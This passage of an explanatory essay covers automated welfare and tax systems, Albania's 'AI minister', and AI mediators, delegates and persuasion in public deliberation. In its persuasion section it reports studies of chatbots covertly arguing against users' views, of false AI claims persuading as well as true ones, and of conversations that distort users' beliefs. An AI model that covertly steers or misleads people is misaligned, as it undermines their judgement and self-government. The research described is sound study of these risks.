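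Claimants' lawyers exposed the problem with help from a law school clinic, and sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated findings that year, and the state's auditor general criticised it in 2016. The governor's administration replaced the agency's director in 2017, and legislators later reduced the penalties. In 2022 the state's supreme court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

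### How much of the harm came from the software?

| Case | Software | Law and policy | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Repeated a false calculation in hundreds of thousands of cases | Claimants had to disprove the debt | Left legal advice out of cabinet papers and ignored tribunal rulings |
| Dutch scandal | Made non-citizens more likely to face a check | Small faults meant repaying everything | Treated groups as fraudsters and set aside a lawyer's warning |
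| MiDAS | Inferred fraud from mismatched records and silence | Penalties of up to four times the debt | Let findings take effect without checking them |

If clerks had done Robodebt's calculation by hand, dividing annual incomes by 26, they would have made the same kind of error but produced far fewer false debts. The agency handled about 20,000 such cases a year before Robodebt, and at its peak the scheme started about that many in a week. In the Dutch case, a perfectly fair model would have spread the checks more evenly between citizens and non-citizens, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined parents who had made small mistakes. In Michigan, clerks might have noticed that a claimant had never opened the questionnaire.

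The opacity that troubles philosophers of algorithmic rule was a problem in the Netherlands but hardly mattered in Australia. Anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could have shown why it was wrong with simple arithmetic. Several lawyers and tribunal members understood this early on but did not have the power to stop it.

### A tax assessment that people can correct

Denmark also uses employers' records to make automated decisions about millions of people, with much better results. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid, and each March the tax authority gives almost every taxpayer a finished assessment. Most people change nothing, but they can add deductions and change many of the figures online until the beginning of May. They can dispute an employer's report with the employer or the authority, and they can appeal.

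The economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority to audit thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers. They found almost no evasion of tax on income that employers and banks had reported, but a good deal on income that taxpayers reported themselves. These findings suggest that the automated part of the system collects the right tax fairly reliably, although they don't show how many people overlook a mistake that costs them money.

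No official looks at most of these tax assessments. Taxpayers can still contest them because they see the figures before the deadline, can recognise their own wages, and don't have to answer an accusation. Mistakes are also easier to correct because employers report wages monthly, so the authority doesn't have to guess when someone earned the money.

In 2015 the Danish government shut down EFI, its automated debt-collection system, after lawyers found that it was collecting some debts unlawfully.

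### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Governments often respond to scandals like these by promising that a person will review each decision. This safeguard is less reliable than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when one's own evidence contradicts it. In an early experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students with a very reliable automated aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events.

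Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made personnel decisions about teachers with the help of a prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction they thought came from an algorithm than one they thought came from a human expert. But in the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed the prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare scandal, which was then in the news, had made officials more careful.

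These results show only that the officials didn't defer to algorithms more than to people, not that they were good at catching errors. A reviewer who trusts an algorithm's bad prediction as much as a colleague's opinion will still approve bad decisions.

More recent experiments give further reasons for doubt:

- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.
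- Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions about images. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more of the wrong suggestions.
- Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and the option of consulting an AI assistant. Compared with people working alone, they did about 25 percentage points better when the assistant was right and about 15 points worse when the researchers had made it wrong.

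Only the first of these studies involved decisions much like those of a benefits office, and none measured what officials do with real cases. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of an algorithm that advised judges on bail in a Wisconsin court. Judges who saw the advice did not decide significantly more accurately than judges who didn't. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges, so human judgement was worth keeping there.

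The Michigan figures fit this mixed picture. Findings that involved an official were wrong 44% of the time, which is about half the error rate of the fully automated findings but still very high. The comparison is rough because officials may have worked on different kinds of cases.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse because they give agencies an excuse to use flawed systems and let them blame junior staff. He proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm suits the task and that reviewers can catch its errors. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

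Agencies can test their reviewers fairly cheaply. They can mix cases with known answers into the queue, ask reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer, and publish how often reviewers overrule the system. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that agreeing with the system should take as much effort as disagreeing. Officials who can approve a rejection with one click but have to write a page to reverse one will reverse too few.

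### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. Agencies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone harmed by a decision can ask the agency to explain the part the system played in it.

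None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a company or agency can't always avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the result.

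The AI Act would also not cover some of the systems that did the most damage. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only applies rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. The Act would cover the Dutch model, but it would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in his new cabinet. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). He reasoned that nobody could bribe it, intimidate it or ask it for favours, Tirana Times reported.

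Diella never legally became a minister. In his decree of 15 September, President Bajram Begaj left it out of the cabinet and made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". The cabinet list printed by Argumentum (2025) includes this duty beside Rama's name. The constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, as the law firm Akin explains in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the word "minister" is inseparable from a physical person who answers to citizens.

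Rama replied on 18 September by using part of his time in parliament to play a video in which the avatar was scripted to say that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The avatar's statement did not address Hazizaj's objection, which was about responsibility rather than biology. Parliament can question a human minister and prosecutors can charge one, but in this case they could hold only Rama to account.

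Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that the opposition Democratic Party announced it would challenge the decree in Albania's Constitutional Court, along with a change to parliament's rules that the majority had passed alone. The court unanimously annulled the rules change in February 2026 because opposition members had not seen the text until the day of the vote, according to its *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026). The ruling concerned parliament's committees and did not decide whether software can be a minister.

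There is no public evidence that Diella has ever decided a tender. The IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot" in October 2025, and he had seen nothing to change his mind when Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) was published. In January 2026, Jakes reported in the *New York Times* that Diella would soon summarise bids to help identify the best-qualified bidder. Seven months later, the government had still not fully explained what Diella's role in tenders would be, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

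*AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) describes 2024 amendments to Albanian law that allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, freeze or unfreeze a tender after a complaint, and monitor contracts. The amendments do not specify who is liable when the AI goes wrong. Brojka considers the announcements about Diella close to public relations, and understands that the government's IT agency, AKSHI, will buy a different system for tenders. As of May 2026, the government had not adopted its draft AI strategy.

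AKSHI, which built Diella, is at the centre of a corruption case. In December 2025 a special court placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. Tirana Times reported measures against eight people in all. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August 2026 courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. The suspect contracts do not cover Diella's development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported in September that the investigation was continuing.

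Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him so that he would withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If this is true, even incorruptible scoring software would not have helped him, because the threat was against a bidder and not the person who scored the bids. Brojka adds that a model trained on past tenders could learn to favour the companies that won them corruptly. Prosecutors and judges, not Diella, uncovered the alleged scheme.

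With less publicity, the Albanian government has also moved procurement from ministries and main agencies to a single Central Purchasing Operator, according to its website. This may do more than an avatar to make purchasing professional, but it also leaves fewer people for anyone who wants to corrupt the process to reach. Brojka's examples from elsewhere suggest a more limited use of AI. Brazil's comptroller, for instance, built a system called Alice that flags possible fraud in tenders for auditors to examine but does not award contracts.

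The use of the actor Anila Bisha's face and voice for Diella is also in dispute. Bisha is suing for €1 million and says in her court filing that she licensed them for one year and only for the website's assistant. The government rejects the claim.

Rama still calls Diella a minister, but he now describes its role much as his critics would. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the United Nations on 25 September 2026 that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer behind it. The government also plans to give members of parliament 83 AI assistants that would transcribe sessions and suggest responses in debates. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* gives the end of 2026 as the target.

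### The United Arab Emirates' two-year target

In February 2026 Diella won an award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates, which hosts the summit, announced that it would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. It had already set up an office in 2025 to use AI in drafting and revising laws, and had said that an AI system would advise the cabinet from January 2026.

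The figure of one half is a target for the spring of 2028, not a measure of current use. It is also hard to interpret, because a simple count would give renewing a driving licence the same weight as cancelling a residence permit. It might also treat an agent that collects documents for an official as equal to one that makes the decision. To judge the programme's results, outsiders would need to know which decisions the agents make, who can stop them, how often officials reverse their decisions and what happens to complaints.

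Other countries could still learn a lot about the technology from the Emirates. The government is rich and can order many agencies to change at once, so it may find out sooner than most whether AI agents from different ministries can work together, how often they make mistakes and whether they save money. Some residents may also be treated more fairly. A foreign worker without connections could do better with software that applies published rules than with an official who does favours for friends.

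It is much harder to learn whether automation leaves people in control in the United Arab Emirates. Hereditary rulers govern the seven emirates. The 40-member Federal National Council mainly advises. The rulers appoint half of its members, and voters chosen by the rulers elect the other half. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, most of whom need a job or a sponsor to stay, and people can go to prison for criticising the state. A low number of complaints could therefore mean that the agents work well or that people are afraid to object.

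Robodebt ended because claimants could sue the government and journalists could publish their stories, and even then it took years. The public did not learn how much officials had known until a later government ordered an inquiry. If an Emirati system made the same mistake, officials might correct it faster, since they could act without a court or parliament. But if they preferred to leave the system unchanged, the people paying the false debts could not vote them out.

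## Whether AI weakens or strengthens public deliberation

Robodebt's victims had little success until they found one another, compared letters and worked out what to argue. Self-government depends on people's ability to do this, as well as on courts and elections. Political theorists use "deliberation" to mean exchanging reasons before a decision while staying open to changing one's mind. AI can help people deliberate, but it can also influence their conclusions or deliberate for them.

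Suppose the city with the bus contract can afford either lower fares or a late bus to the outskirts, and asks residents which they want. Leila cleans offices until midnight and wants the bus. A chatbot could help her argue for it by finding what late buses cost elsewhere and turning her notes into a speech. She would still choose what to say and hear the replies, but she would get less practice at making a case, and the chatbot might influence what she argues.

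The city could instead use AI as a mediator. Leila and her neighbours would send in their opinions, and the software would draft a statement for them to accept or criticise. She would still have to form a view, and nobody could shout her down. But she might never meet the pensioner who needs lower fares, and whoever ran the software would influence how it combined the residents' opinions.

Or Leila could have an AI delegate that knew her opinions and argued, bargained or voted for her in meetings while she was at work. She would be represented, but she would not hear anyone else's reasons.

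### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement if they argued freely and as equals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

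1. Everyone privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The software counted the predicted rankings like votes to decide which drafts to show the group.
4. The participants ranked these drafts themselves, and the winner went back to the group.
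5. Everyone privately criticised the winner, and the machine used the criticisms to write revised statements.
6. The participants ranked the revisions, then chose between the best revision and the original winner.

The counting rule, known as the Schulze method, picks any statement that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Suppose two residents want the late bus, two want lower fares, and the second choice of all four is a statement that the city should "help the passengers who need it most". A fifth resident ranks that statement first. It beats both the late bus and lower fares by three votes to two, so it wins even though it was only one person's favourite. All five can accept it, but the council can't use it to decide between the late bus and lower fares.

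The experiments had 5,734 participants. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. Since the human mediators were amateurs, the experiment does not show that the machine would do better than a professional.

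Participants' opinions also converged. In one large set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. Mediation in general, rather than AI, may have caused the change, because opinions seemed to converge just as much when the human mediator's statement won.

In divided groups, people in the minority made up 29% of the group on average. The machine's first statements gave their opinions about that much weight, and its revised statements gave them more weight, 36%. But opinion still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

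The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no expert witnesses. The same team ran it, so it is not an independent replication.

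### Why agreement is not a decision

A participant may endorse a group statement because she agrees with it or because it fairly describes what the group disagrees about, but neither kind of endorsement gives the group authority over anyone else. Nobody elected the 200 members of the virtual assembly, and nobody could have removed them if their advice had turned out badly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject, not binding policy. If the council received a statement in favour of the late bus, it would still have to find the money and answer to the passengers whose fares stayed high.

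Some critics doubt that agreement should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that software built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because Habermas did not think people should organise their discussions around reaching consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that choosing what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine opinions builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. In the bus example, a rule that weighed how badly each person needed the service might have led to a different result.

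The designers could meet part of this criticism by including a group's disagreements in the machine's statements. A statement that everyone wants safer late-night travel but disagrees about raising fares to pay for it would be more useful to the council than a vague compromise. Tessler and colleagues allow for statements like this.

The machine also lacks some of what other forums provide. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants, so a group that is wrong about what a bus costs may produce a well-written statement that repeats the mistake. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that people who never talk to each other may not build the trust they need to carry out what they agreed.

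An AI-written group statement becomes harder to check as the group grows. A participant can read four other opinions and see whether the statement reflects them, but can't do this with a thousand. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could check their own table's statement and see what happened to it at each later stage. This approach still needs testing, and a concern that only one table raised could disappear at the next stage.

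Governments have begun to use simple AI tools to consult thousands of people at once. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, suggested ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on one another's suggestions. AI software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results for local leaders, who did not have to follow them. The exercise reached far more people than a town meeting could, but most of them voted on short suggestions rather than answering one another's arguments.

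### Delegates and digital twins

Even a good mediator takes up people's time, so some researchers want AI to take part on people's behalf. A "digital twin" is a model built from data about a person to predict what that person would say or do. In 2024 Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo trained language models on people's choices between policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted a person's other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone backed all the policies of the candidate closest to their politics. In 2025 Daniel Jarrett and colleagues proposed a stricter test, that a group should reach the same outcome with a person's AI delegate as it would have with the person. To pass, Leila's delegate would have to predict how she would respond to the pensioner, as well as what she thinks now.

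In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report what happened when they gave the public access to a platform for AI delegates. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's opinions. It then joins discussions at regular intervals, usually without asking the user. In each discussion, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the platform then recalculates the result. They also get a weekly email asking them to check one of their agent's recent actions.

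Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only eight ever revised one. Some of the others may have had nothing to correct, but many probably never looked. If Leila moved to a daytime job and no longer needed the late bus, her delegate could go on supporting it for years. Correcting its notes would affect only future discussions, so she would still have to find and change its earlier contributions one by one. On the platform, an edit that fixes a mistake also looks the same as one made because the user changed their mind.

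The agents' opinions also resembled one another too closely. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with 1 meaning practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, though there were only 33 of the latter. Agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar as those of the platform's own agents, and agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

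Shared errors are much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 residents want the late bus rather than lower fares, and each resident's AI delegate has a 10% chance of voting the wrong way. If the errors are independent, most cancel out, and the bus wins with about 5,160 votes. But suppose the delegates all run on a model that tends to favour lower fares, and 10% of the bus supporters' delegates vote the wrong way while the others make no errors. The bus then gets 4,680 votes and loses, even though there are 520 errors instead of about 1,000.

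Even a perfectly accurate delegate would take away Leila's chance to change her mind. If she met the pensioner, she might learn that he skips medical appointments because he can't afford the fare, and he might learn that she walks home along an unlit road. Their delegates could exchange the same facts and agree on a compromise while Leila and the pensioner each still thought the other was selfish. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their platform leaves most of this reconsidering to the agents, although users may change their minds when they read the results.

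Human representatives also hold outdated opinions and misjudge what people want. But a councillor has to defend a vote in public and can lose the next election over it, whereas thousands of private AI delegates can make the same mistake without anyone noticing. Still, someone who works nights may have no voice at all without a delegate. This is a good reason to let delegates present their users' views at a meeting, but a much weaker reason to let them cast binding votes.

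### How persuasive is AI?

A chatbot that helps Leila write her speech could also change what she wants to say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare. After a text conversation of typically 14 minutes, AI had moved people's opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale and the debaters by about 8, compared with people who had chatted about something unpolitical. AI also did better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money to a charity that the fundraisers' firm had collected for over many years.

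AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When it had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, was a good predictor of how far opinions moved. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner's claims were false. This is a serious problem for deliberation, which is supposed to favour the side with better reasons.

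Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reached a more reassuring result. They had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, over eight weeks, the chatbot argued against their opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for a specific proposal by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, though a small change did appear on a more sensitive scale. A single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject shifted other participants' support by 21 points.

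Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the chatbot's arguments, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it usually did so in a sentence or two. People whose everyday conversations offered more openings heard more of these arguments but were no more persuaded. Those in the covert group were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

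The two studies are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how a long political conversation with AI affects people, while Velez and colleagues also measured how rarely people have such conversations. According to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later.

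But official deliberation platforms could remove much of this protection. If the city asked every resident to spend 15 minutes discussing the buses with the same AI system, it would recreate the conditions in which AI was most persuasive. A company that wanted to influence the result would no longer have to wait for the subject to come up. The covert experiment also tested only one issue, and its instructions were deliberately cautious, so a company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect.

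Persuasive AI could also help people with little money or influence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Night workers could use such a model to argue with a bus company that employs professional lobbyists. But the company could use it too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even with equal access, the model's developer could decide which positions it would argue for.

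*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to make them more confident failed. Less confident citizens might listen to each other more, or they might take less part in politics.

### What reliance does to people's abilities

People who depend on AI to argue for them may lose the ability to notice when it argues badly. Evidence on this comes mostly from outside politics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), whose lead authors work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one of its hypothetical examples, someone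 who wants to save a forest asks AI to write her comment on a planned development, and the comment fails to express her position.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had taken an action they regretted. These figures probably miss many cases, because people seldom return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice. The classifications were also approximate. In tests, more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a scale of only four levels.

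Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 5% of conversations on society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Among conversations that users chose to rate, this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who gave ratings may have changed. Users also rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average, so training a chatbot to win approval could make the problem worse.

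Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only when people need that skill to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost little if she has satellite navigation. For Leila, the skills that matter might include reading the council's budget and noticing a missing step in an argument.

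Their study covered single conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone's abilities declined. Longer studies give some cause for concern. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one growth that can become cancerous in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall.

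Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary one solved 48% more of the practice problems but did 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

Neither study shows that citizens who use AI get worse at arguing about politics. Many people have never had much practice at it, and they might learn more from a patient chatbot than they would lose by using it. The Turkish experiment suggests that the effect depends largely on whether the chatbot does the work for people or helps them do it. A chatbot that asked Leila how she would answer a pensioner on a low income would prepare her better for the meeting than one that wrote her speech for her.

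### Keeping the decision with citizens

Whoever sets the question makes part of the decision. Leila can choose between a late bus and lower fares, but she might want to ask why the city is spending so much on a car park. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model drafted the questions and researchers vetted them. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) describes a French project, Democratic Commons, that would use AI to let citizens identify their ten most widely shared priorities before a presidential election, or help set the agenda of a citizens' assembly. The project limits AI to tasks such as translating, summarising, moderating and helping people put their views into words. Reber complains that most platforms offer improved surveys instead of deliberation.

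Yao points out that people also need to notice when a measurable target has replaced the original purpose. If the city's software was built to maximize approval of its statements, for example, officials might come to treat approval as proof that residents had discussed the issue well.

People should also rank the final statements themselves, as they did in the experiments, and be able to reject all of them. As groups grow, organisers may be tempted to rely instead on the software's predictions of how people would vote. After the ranking, the council should vote publicly and explain any departure from what residents recommended, so that residents know whom to hold responsible.

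To guard against steering, the city could have models from two companies each draft a statement from the same opinions and let residents compare the statements. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly send chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers have become more political. The city could also limit how much its chatbot writes, because AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when it had to write short messages slowly. Residents would get less information from each reply but have more time to question it.

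Delegates need rules that make it easy for users to change their minds. Low and colleagues suggest asking users who edit an opinion whether the delegate made a mistake or they now think differently. They also suggest keeping notes in a form that allows a correction to be applied to everything the delegate wrote because of the mistake. A delegate's instructions could also expire after a few months unless its user renewed them.

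Renewals and confirmations take up the time people hoped to save, and experience with Habermolt suggests most would ignore them. The city could ask for them only when a decision would be hard to undo. Leila's delegate might comment on bus shelter design without consulting her, but it should not be able to support a ten-year contract until she has seen the main arguments on each side and given her answer.
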